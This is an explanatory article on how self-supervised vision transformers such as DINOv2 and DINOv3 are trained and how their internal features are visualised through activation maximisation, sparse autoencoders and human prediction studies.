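# Visual features in self-supervised vision models such as DINOv2: how they are visualised and how far they match human concepts

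## DINOv2, its training, and what counts as a feature

DINOv2 is a family of computer vision models that Meta AI released in 2023. Each model turns a photograph into lists of numbers, which other programs can use to classify the picture, outline the objects in it or estimate how far away they are. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the models on photographs alone, without captions or category labels. Even so, parts of the trained network respond to recognisable properties of an image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes internal signals that follow the outlines of objects, and others that respond to shadows or to converging perspective lines. A *feature* is a property of this kind, one that some part of the model's activity responds to. Researchers want to know which features these models respond to, how to visualise them, and whether they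 match anything a person would name.

### One photograph through the network

DINOv2 is a vision transformer (ViT). Transformers were developed for language, where they process sequences of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to images by giving it a sequence of image patches.

DINOv2 divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches, arranged in 16 rows of 16. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A linear layer turns these values into a vector called the *patch token*, which has 384 numbers in the smallest model and 1,536 in the largest, and the network adds information about the patch's position. Another vector, the *class token*, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. Some versions also have four *register tokens*, extra vectors that the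 model can use for global computation. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed them to remove artefacts from the patch tokens, and they add less than 2% to the computation. The first transformer layer therefore receives 257 vectors, or 261 with register tokens.

Each layer has two steps. The attention step adds to each token a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, so the token for a patch showing the tip of an ear can include information from patches showing the rest of the head. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The largest DINOv2 model has 40 of these layers. The final layer still outputs 256 patch tokens, each tied to its place in the picture, but each token can now carry information from anywhere in the image.

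### Training by self-distillation

In ordinary distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network that has already been trained. DINO, the method Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, instead builds the teacher from the student during training. DINOv2 uses the same approach.

One step of training goes as follows. The program takes a photograph and cuts out two large crops and, in the usual recipe, eight small ones. It distorts the crops at random, shifting their colours and blurring some of them. The student processes all ten crops. The teacher, which has the same architecture but different weights, processes only the two large ones. For each crop a small extra network, the projection head, turns the class token into a list of scores, about 128,000 of them in the largest DINOv2.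 Nobody assigns these scores a meaning. A softmax function then converts them into a probability distribution:

$$P_s(x)^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\left(g_s(x)^{(k)}/\tau_s\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(g_s(x)^{(j)}/\tau_s\right)}$$

Here $g_s(x)^{(k)}$ is the student's score number $k$ for crop $x$, and the temperature $\tau_s$ controls how peaked the distribution is. The teacher's distribution $P_t$ has the same form with its own temperature. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution for one crop and the student's distribution for a different crop of the same photograph:

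$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{x \in G}\ \sum_{x' \in V,\ x' \neq x}\ \sum_k P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

$G$ contains the two large crops and $V$ contains all ten, which makes 18 pairs. The loss is low when the student's output for a small part of the picture matches the teacher's output for most of it.

The teacher learns nothing from this loss directly. After each step its weights $\theta_t$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta_s$:

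$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

In DINOv2, $\lambda$ rises from 0.994 to 1, so at the start the teacher's weights move 0.6% of the way toward the student's at each step. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher, as a moving average of the student, outperformed it throughout training. When they copied the student's weights into the teacher instead, training failed to converge.

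If both networks produce the same output for every photograph, they agree perfectly but have learned nothing, a failure called *collapse*. DINO prevents it with two operations on the teacher's output. Centering subtracts a running average from the scores, which keeps any one score from dominating but pushes the distribution towards uniformity. Sharpening uses a low temperature to make the distribution less uniform. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a test in which DINO collapsed without centering.

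DINOv2 replaces centering with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales the scores across a whole batch of images so that all of them come into use. It also adds a term called KoLeo, which spreads the class tokens of different images apart. For $n$ images, with $d_i$ the distance from image $i$'s vector to its nearest neighbour,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log d_i$$

Oquab and colleagues found that switching to Sinkhorn-Knopp did not change classification accuracy, and that adding KoLeo raised the score on a landmark-retrieval benchmark from 55.6 to 63.9.

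So far the loss has dealt only with class tokens. A second loss, from *iBOT* (2021), trains the patch tokens. The program hides some patches of a large crop from the student by putting a placeholder vector in their place, and gives the teacher the whole crop. At each hidden position $i$, the student must match the teacher's distribution for the patch that belongs there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

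In this shorthand, each term also sums over the scores. The student is trained to match the teacher's description of the patch, so it never has to reproduce pixels. Removing this masking term lowered the ADE20K benchmark score of a linear classifier that labels every region of a scene from the patch tokens, from 47.1 to 44.2. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The full DINOv2 loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$.

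### Data and scale

DINOv2 was trained without labels, but human choices still shaped its data. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in a list of existing datasets, so the selection reflects what people had thought worth photographing and collecting. The resulting dataset, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. About 112 million of them either come from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled object photographs, or were selected because they resemble ImageNet images. Another million were selected because they resemble 1,880 images from DTD, a dataset of textures, and a further million were selected for each of three depth-estimation datasets.

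DINOv2 comes in four sizes, which the project's README on PyPI, the Python package index, lists as 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Only the largest was trained as described above. The other three were trained by distillation from it, without masking, so a feature in a smaller model may come from imitating the largest one.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) keeps DINOv2's training method but enlarges almost everything. Its main model has 6.7 billion parameters and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The patches are 16 pixels wide and the large crops have grown to 256 pixels, so each large crop still yields 256 patches. Most of the training data is a balanced selection of 1,689 million images from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures.

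Long training at this scale damaged the patch tokens. Classification went on improving, but segmentation declined after roughly 200,000 steps, and patches with nothing in common came to have similar tokens. The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint of the model as a reference. Let $X_S$ hold the current patch tokens of an image, one per row and scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold those of the checkpoint. The extra loss is

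$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Each product is a table of similarities between all pairs of patches. The tokens can change freely as long as that table stays close to the old one. Segmentation recovered within 10,000 steps. The content of a patch token therefore depends on how long the model was trained and how the token was constrained during training, so a finding about DINOv2 may not apply to DINOv3.

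### Neurons, directions and dictionary atoms

Researchers disagree about which part of the model to examine for features. The simplest candidate is a *neuron*, one coordinate of an activation vector. A second is a *direction* in activation space, read by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector. A third is a *dictionary atom*, one of the vectors in a large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. This small network is trained on the model's activations and rewrites each one as a sum of a few atoms.

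A made-up example with two neurons shows how the readings differ. Suppose the network represents stripes by the vector (0.8, 0.6), fur by (0.8, −0.6) and sky by (−1, 0). A patch with stripes at strength 5 then has the activation 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3).

| Patch contains | Activation | First neuron | Stripe direction | Stripe atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, strength 5 | (4, 3) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
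| Fur, strength 5 | (4, −3) | 4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Stripes and fur, 5 each | (8, 0) | 8 | 6.4 | 5 |

The first neuron gives 4 for stripes and 4 for fur. It is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to unrelated things, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one. The stripe direction separates the two better, but fur still affects its value somewhat because the stripe and fur vectors are not at right angles. The atom's coefficient is correct in every row because the dictionary method looks for the fewest atoms that add up to the activation. This works only because the dictionary contains the true vectors, and in a real network nobody has the true vectors to compare with.

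The example also stores three features in two neurons. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it works as long as few features are active at once. When stripes and fur are at 5 and sky is at 8, their contributions cancel to (0, 0), leaving no trace of any of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the conditions as sparsity and a tolerance for some interference, which makes rare features natural candidates for superposition.

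*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, though superposition may be a cause of polysemantic neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features at right angles, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), fit into two neurons without interference, but both affect the first neuron's activation. Much of the evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. Those in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed both polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons, as real image classifiers do, but the paper treats its results on the geometry of features as much less certain to generalise.

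Fel and colleagues regard neurons as the wrong unit for analysing DINOv2 and instead use a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, more than twenty times the number of dimensions in the largest DINOv2 token. This choice assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations are sparse sums of nearly orthogonal directions.

### Texture, shape and concept

Cutting a photograph of a cat into tiles and shuffling them preserves the look of the fur but destroys the arrangement of ears above eyes above muzzle. *Texture* is the local surface pattern that survives shuffling, and *configural shape* is the arrangement of parts across the whole object, which is lost. A short piece of outline looks like shape, but it fits inside one tile and survives as texture does, so a detector for edges or curves is no evidence that a model represents configural shape.

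A *concept*, unlike a feature, is a property that people recognise and can name. Oquab and colleagues matched patch tokens between pictures and found that tokens from an aeroplane's wing matched those from a bird's wing. The same match could occur if the tokens encoded "wing", "thin part sticking out sideways from a body", or a property with no English name, so it doesn't establish that the model has the concept "wing". Calling the feature a wing detector would require showing that it responds to many kinds of wings but not to fins, oars or outstretched arms.

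### Which features the training could favour

DINOv2's training method suggests which features it should learn. Two crops of a zebra may show its head and its flank, in different tints. To give matching outputs for both, the networks must represent something that both crops contain, such as stripes. Exact hue and position don't help, since they change from crop to crop. Masking should also encourage features that represent how a texture continues or where an outline is heading, because the student network can fill in a hidden patch only from its surroundings. If this hypothesis is right, the features should represent texture well, but configural shape only to the extent that the crops are big enough to hold most of an object.

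This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, tested part of it by retraining a ViT of about 300 million parameters on ImageNet with parts of the recipe removed. For their main measure, they took a marked point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, found the most similar patch token in a picture of another cat, and counted how often the match was close to the corresponding point.

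| Training | Points matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Two large crops, class-token loss only | 31.2 |
| The same plus eight small crops | 32.0 |
| The same plus eight small crops and the masked-patch loss | 42.5 |
| Four recoloured copies of a single crop | 20.1 |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 10.6 |
| Large crops from two different pictures of one category | 7.3 |
| Masked-patch loss only | 6.8 |

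Displaced crops clearly matter, and colour changes cannot replace them. The masked-patch loss helps a great deal when added to the class-token loss but achieves almost nothing by itself. Rewarding whatever survives cropping does not seem to be enough, because pairing a large crop with small ones also does this, yet that run nearly failed. Training seems to need two large, overlapping views. When Sunagad and colleagues varied the crop size, matching was best with crops that covered about 60% of the picture. The measure concerns object parts, so it does not show whether the same ingredients produce texture detectors.

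Evidence on texture comes from *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers or regressors trained on a frozen model's activations. If a probe can predict a property, the activations contain that property in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained models of four sizes with and without the masked-patch loss, then used probes to predict each patch's colours, edge orientations and texture statistics. The loss made little difference in the two smaller sizes, but in the two larger ones it lowered all six probe scores at the last layer. In large networks, then, masking seems to move the final layer away from surface appearance, so texture detectors may be easier to find in earlier layers. These models, too, were trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller than DINOv2's training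 set.

### What "emergent" claims

A feature is *emergent* if it arises from training even though neither the labels nor the training objective specified it. Oquab and colleagues use the phrase "emerging property" for the way DINOv2's patch tokens line up with object parts, since nothing in the training dealt with parts. The term doesn't specify the cause, which could be the architecture, the images or the self-supervised objective. Testing each possibility requires its own control.

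To test whether a feature depends on the training objective, a model can be compared with the same architecture trained on the same images with labels. Caron and colleagues did this for object outlines by turning the class token's attention into a mask and measuring its overlap with the true object. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the DINO model scored 45.9 and the label-trained one 27.3, so the outlines do depend on how the network learned. They are probably not specific to DINO, however, because Caron and colleagues thought that such masks appear across self-supervised methods.

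The training images are a more serious worry for DINOv2 because some were chosen for their similarity to images in texture and depth datasets. Oquab and colleagues trained one model on LVD-142M and another on 142 million unselected web images. With a linear probe on ADE20K, the model trained on unselected images scored slightly higher at segmentation (48.5 against 47.7), so good segmentation evidently did not require the hand-picked seed datasets. However, that model was less accurate at recognising plant and animal species, at 76.4% against 86.4%.

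These comparisons concern whole abilities. One could test a single detector, such as one for woven fabric, by running the same search on a network with random weights and on one trained with labels on the same images. If the label-trained network also had a fabric detector, the detector would still count as emergent, but it could not be attributed to self-supervision in particular.

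## Images synthesised to excite a chosen feature

*Activation maximisation* creates an image that excites a chosen unit in the network. A program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step so that the unit responds as strongly as possible. Ideally, the finished picture contains only what raises the unit's activity. Another method is to run thousands of photographs through the network and note which ones excite each unit, but those photographs usually have several things in common. If they all show tweed jackets, for example, the unit may respond to the weave, the brown colour or the lapels.

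### The algorithm

Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe a current version. The basic loop is short:

1. Choose a unit and freeze the network's weights.
2. Fill an image $x$ with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation $f(x)$ with respect to every pixel value.
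4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises $f$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient, but there the weights change and the images stay fixed. The procedure finds a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

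Vision transformers also require a choice of $f$, because a neuron has a separate value for each patch token (256 in a standard DINOv2 input). $f$ is usually the sum of these values, which favours images that excite the neuron in every patch. An image tiled with the same motif may therefore be a result of the summing, and not evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to repetition.

### Two units small enough to solve by hand

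Take a linear unit $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the activation grows without limit as the image gets more intense, and the problem only has an answer if we fix the image's length $\|x\| = r$. Then

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\, r \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. The maximum is at $\theta = 0$, which means that the best image is $w$ itself, scaled to length $r$. With $w = (3, 4)$ and images of length 5, the image (5, 0) gives 15, (0, 5) gives 20 and (3, 4) gives 25. For this unit the method works perfectly, since the picture is the pattern that the unit detects.

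A unit may respond to either of two patterns, as in $f(x) = \max(w_1 \cdot x,\ w_2 \cdot x)$, where $w_1 = (1, 0)$ is a dog's face and $w_2 = (0, 1)$ is a car. If the random start is (0.6, 0.5), the first term is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.5 gives (1.1, 0.5), which we scale back to length 1 to get (0.91, 0.41). The next step gives (0.96, 0.28), and further steps converge to (1, 0), the dog's face. A start at (0.5, 0.6) would have led to the car instead. Someone who made only the first image would take the unit for a dog detector and miss its response to cars.

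A polysemantic unit can also produce an image that blends its features. In the earlier example, the first neuron had the value 4 for stripes or fur alone and 8 for both together. Maximising it would favour striped fur, and the image would look just like one made for a true detector of striped fur.

### Why the raw result is noise

In real networks, optimising an image to excite a unit without some constraint usually produces fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person, even though the unit responds to it very strongly.

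The number of pixels explains much of this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear unit has weights of +0.01 and −0.01 in an irregular pattern. Changing every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. An object covering a hundredth of the image has about 1,505 values. Even if it changed each of them by 0.5 in the right direction, it would add only about 7.5. Many tiny changes can therefore have more effect than one visible object, and together they look like noise. Zhu and Cangelosi connect this to *adversarial examples*, which are images with imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify them. A program can generate these by a similar gradient ascent.

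In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used an established method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories from a label-trained ViT, then compared their frequencies with those of real photographs. A high frequency here means brightness that alternates over a few pixels. The synthesised images had far more high-frequency energy than the photographs. The researchers did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

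The noise is therefore a real finding about the network, which does respond to such patterns. But it is weak evidence of what the unit responds to in photographs, which is usually what researchers want to know.

### The remedies and what each one assumes

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $R$ for unnatural images:

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x\ f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

A common choice for $R$ is *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder. Total variation also penalises real edges, so if a unit detects fine hair or a tight weave, a strong penalty removes that texture from the image.

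Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the feature after these changes keep getting stronger. Shifting stripes one pixel wide by one pixel swaps light and dark and reverses their effect on a linear unit, so over many random shifts the gains cancel. The same shift hardly changes a band twenty pixels wide. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka used such transformations in *Inceptionism* (2015), the Google post that led to DeepDream. DeepDream became famous for starting from a photograph instead of noise and amplifying whatever a layer already responded to, which filled clouds with animals.

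In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised the image as a set of waves. A Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes any image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. If $z$ holds the waves and $s$ is a list of scale factors that are larger for low frequencies, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. An equal step in every entry of $z$ now changes broad patterns more than fine ones. The scale factors do the work here. Up to a constant, the Fourier transform is only a rotation of the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in rotated coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but their algorithm has no scale factors, so any smoothness probably comes from the random transformations that they also apply.

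A stronger remedy is a learned image prior, which restricts the search to images that a generative network trained on real photographs can produce. The results look realistic even for large models. Fel and colleagues avoid this approach because nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if every dog in the generator's training photographs has two ears, the image synthesised for a unit that responds to a single ear will show a dog with two.

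None of these remedies helps with the unit that responds to dogs and cars. For that problem Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a *diversity term*. The program optimises several images together and subtracts a penalty for their similarity:

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_n}\ \sum_i f(x_i)\ -\ \mu \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

In the toy case, two dog images score $2 - \mu$, while a dog and a car score 2, so maximising the score gives the pair that shows both patterns. However, a large $\mu$ would also push apart two images for the simple linear unit, although that unit detects only one pattern, and a researcher might read a meaning into the difference.

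### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues argue that the scale factors of the 2017 method stop working in very deep networks, where high frequencies get through no matter how many transformations one adds. Their alternative, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint.

Each wave in an image has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mostly by phase, because an edge appears wherever the crests of many waves line up. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

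$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the list of average magnitudes over the image collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The finished image is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^\star})$. The constraint halves the number of values to optimise and removes the penalty weight $\lambda$. The only remaining transformations are uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and a random crop that covers on average a quarter of the image. A run takes 256 steps, and the program averages the pixel gradients over these steps to make a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered little.

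Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with direct optimisation of pixels, using 500 images, each made to excite the output unit for one ImageNet category. Their *plausibility* score is the distance, measured inside the network, between a synthesised image and real photographs of its category. FID compares the statistics of the synthesised images with those of real ones. Lower is better for both.

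| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID, pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |

Six other classifiers assigned the intended category to 48% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images, depending on the classifier and the source network. But plausibility and FID scores improve when images resemble photographs, and MACO builds in part of that resemblance. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well. *VITAL* (2025) reports that MACO images of 1,024 pixels seemed easier to read than those of 224 pixels but were no better on FID or classification scores.

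The human test is better evidence. Each of the 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a different part of each hidden by a square, and chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more. Some also saw images synthesised for the unit, while a control group did not. Compared with the control group, participants who saw plain MACO images had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly, and those who saw masked MACO images had twice the odds. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant advantage over seeing no synthesised images. The ViT was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

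This test used output units for 19 categories, including broccoli, hot dog and cowboy boot. A participant who recognises broccoli in the synthesised image can answer by looking for broccoli in the photograph. This could be much harder for an inner feature with no familiar name. Separate experiments have examined whether synthesised images mislead people.

The fixed magnitudes could hide certain features, especially texture detectors. An image's magnitudes determine how strongly pixels a given distance apart are correlated on average, so under the formula all MACO images share the same correlations. MACO therefore cannot produce a plain blue sky. It also cannot produce a regular weave that fills the frame, because the weave's energy sits at a few frequencies while $r$ spreads energy over all of them. The weave can still cover part of the picture, but other content has to supply the remaining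 frequencies, and a viewer may mistake that content for part of the feature. Fel and colleagues make the related point that showing what a network relies on, including spurious features, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

In the MACO ablation on FlexiViT, the average output value was about 5 with the crop and noise, 8.2 without the crop, and 11.7 without either. The Fourier method without transformations reached 12.4. So for output units, fixing the magnitudes reduces activation only slightly, while the crop and noise reduce it far more. The crop probably also affects how the pictures look. If any random quarter of the image has to excite the unit, several small objects will work better than one large one. The size and number of objects in a MACO picture are therefore weak evidence about the feature.

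### Transformers trained with labels or captions

All the networks in the MACO tests were classifiers trained with labels. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) is a broader survey. It visualises 38 ViT variants, along with versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, but no models from the DINO family.

Their method maximises the sum of a unit's values over all patches, with a penalty on total variation. At each of 400 steps, it averages over eight altered copies of the image, each with a random shift of up to 32 pixels, a colour change and added noise. The noise decreases to zero by the end of the run. They paired each result with the ImageNet photographs that excite the unit most.

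How readable the pictures were depended heavily on the choice of unit. In the main model, ViT-B/16, each token has 768 numbers, which the feed-forward step expands to 3,072 and then compresses again. Units in the expanded layer gave readable pictures. The queries, keys and values, the vectors that the attention step uses to compare tokens and pass information between them, mostly gave high-frequency patterns, especially in deeper layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many features into 768 numbers, which amounts to superposition.

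Another possible explanation is that the individual coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary. Attention depends on queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating both together changes every coordinate but leaves the network's output the same. In the expanded layer, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from other directions. If the choice of coordinates is the only problem, well-chosen directions among the keys should give readable pictures, which the other explanation does not predict.

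The pictures progressed with depth from edges and textures through parts to whole objects, as they do in convolutional networks. The picture for one unit in layer 5 looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the unit responded to the gravel but not the lizard. In the last layer, however, a unit for shopping carts responded almost evenly across the whole photograph. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier to single patch tokens, it was still right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% in normal use. The last layer of these models therefore seems to spread the same information over all tokens. This is unlikely to be true of DINOv2, because a linear classifier can label the regions of a scene from its final patch tokens.

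Zhu and Cangelosi visualised ordinary token coordinates in the first five layers of a ViT-B/16 trained with labels. The images for layers 1 and 2 showed dots, lines and stripes, and those for layer 5 showed more complex patterns that spanned the image. These results are compatible with the failures above, because Ghiasi and colleagues also found roughly meaningful images for low-dimensional units in early layers.

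The training method seemed to matter most in deep layers. In label-trained models, units there responded to single objects or common backgrounds. In CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found a layer-10 unit that they connect with morbidity and another that they connect with music. The synthesised image for the morbidity unit resembles skulls and tombstones, but the photographs that excite it also include bloody weapons and zombies. The broad label came from the photographs, because the synthesised image shows only one way to excite the unit. For another unit, the synthesised image shows a crowd of people, but the photographs suggest that any repeated object excites it.

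### Images made from DINOv2 and DINOv3

The closest counterpart to these studies for DINOv2 visualises dictionary atoms instead of neurons. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one shared dictionary of 6,144 atoms on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from captions) and a ViT trained on labels. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into coefficients for these shared atoms. For a chosen atom, the researchers ran MACO once per model to synthesise the image that most raises the atom's coefficient in that model.

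The atoms shown include curves, crosses, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. For simple patterns, the DINOv2 images had larger motifs than those of the other two models, and DINOv2 also responded more strongly to large curves. All three models went through the same procedure, so the crop alone should not produce such a difference. But the size comparison is based on looking at a selection of pictures. A more direct test would be to draw curves of many widths and measure the atom's response in each model.

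A synthesised image can suggest that a feature responds to more than photographs show. Thasarathan and colleagues' "brown grass" atom is active on grass in photographs, but for some of the models the synthesised image also contains birds. They conclude that animals influence the atom too. The search could also have added birds because they often appear with grass in the training images.

The undated blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* uses the small DINOv3 model, whose class token has 384 numbers. It starts by inverting the class token of a photograph, which means searching for a new image whose class token points in the same direction. The search maximises the cosine similarity $e \cdot d / (\|e\|\|d\|)$ between the new image's class token $e$ and the target direction $d$, here the photograph's class token. To suppress noise, the method penalises total variation and crops and alters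 the image at every step, much as DINOv3's training does. It also generates the image with an untrained transformer, which favours smooth structure without adding knowledge of real photographs.

Inverting a photograph of an alpine lake gave a scene with mountains, snow and water. Repeated runs gave different scenes, with stronger colours than the original and misplaced or duplicated objects. The post attributes much of this to the image generation. The class token may also be partly responsible, because training pushed different crops of a photograph towards the same output, which does little to make the token encode exactly where things are.

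The post then trains a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 atoms on the class tokens and uses each atom's direction as the target. Cosine similarity is a stricter objective than the usual dot product. In the stripes-and-fur example, the dot product with the stripe direction is 5 for stripes alone and 6.4 for stripes with fur, so maximising it would favour the mixture. The cosine similarity is 1 for stripes alone and 0.8 for the mixture, so maximising it favours the pure pattern.

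Atoms 1511 and 2314 both produced pictures of strawberries. The first seemed to show one strawberry and the second a group, but it was unclear from the pictures whether the difference was number, size or wholeness. The post reports tests of both atoms on controlled images to find out. Enlarging a strawberry raised 1511, and shrinking it raised 2314, down to a size of about 30 pixels. With the size held constant, more strawberries raised 2314 and lowered 1511. A large whole strawberry gave 0.51 on atom 1511, while a sliced one gave only 0.07. The post concludes that 1511 stands for single, large, whole strawberries. The tests used very few images and no other red fruit, so this interpretation is still provisional.

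Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid the search altogether. They take the patch tokens of a real photograph from DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 and change the coefficient $z_k$ of one atom by a factor $\gamma$:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

Here $h$ is a patch token and $w_k$ is the atom's vector. The edit applies only to the patches where the atom is most active. The edited tokens pass through the last layer, and a decoder trained to rebuild images from such tokens turns them into a picture. In one example, an atom appeared from photographs to represent pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Raising the atom's coefficient turned the tail white, which supported the colour interpretation.

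To test whether such pictures help, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, various kinds of evidence about an atom and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would score 50%. For DINOv3 the accuracies were:

| Evidence about the atom | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same plus edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
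| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same plus edited pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The edited pictures raised the score by one or two points on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs in which the atom is barely active helped much more, and using them doesn't require a decoder.

The decoder is a learned image prior, so some of what appears in the image may come from the decoder's training, a weakness that Fel and colleagues describe. The edits are also imprecise. Gu and colleagues checked whether the atom's activation moved in the intended direction, and it did so only 64.4% of the time for patch atoms and 87.0% for class-token atoms, which they steered through combinations of patch atoms. A picture meant to show more of a patch atom may therefore show less of it, so researchers should measure the atom again in the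 finished image before interpreting it.

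## Tests of whether synthesised images explain a unit

If a synthesised image explains a unit, people who have studied the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Since 2020, researchers have tested this with human participants, mostly using images made with the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017. The synthesised images helped participants make these predictions, but photographs that strongly excite the unit helped at least as much, and usually more.

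### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. Each unit was a channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, and they averaged its activation over all positions. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that excites a unit strongly and one that barely excites it, and had to pick the one that excites it more. They could also see nine reference images that strongly excite the unit and nine that excite it least. These references were either all synthesised or all photographs.

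In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs, while guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants compared different displays, and participants did better with photographs in all of them. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. Choosing units with especially readable pictures, rather than picking units at random, also made little difference.

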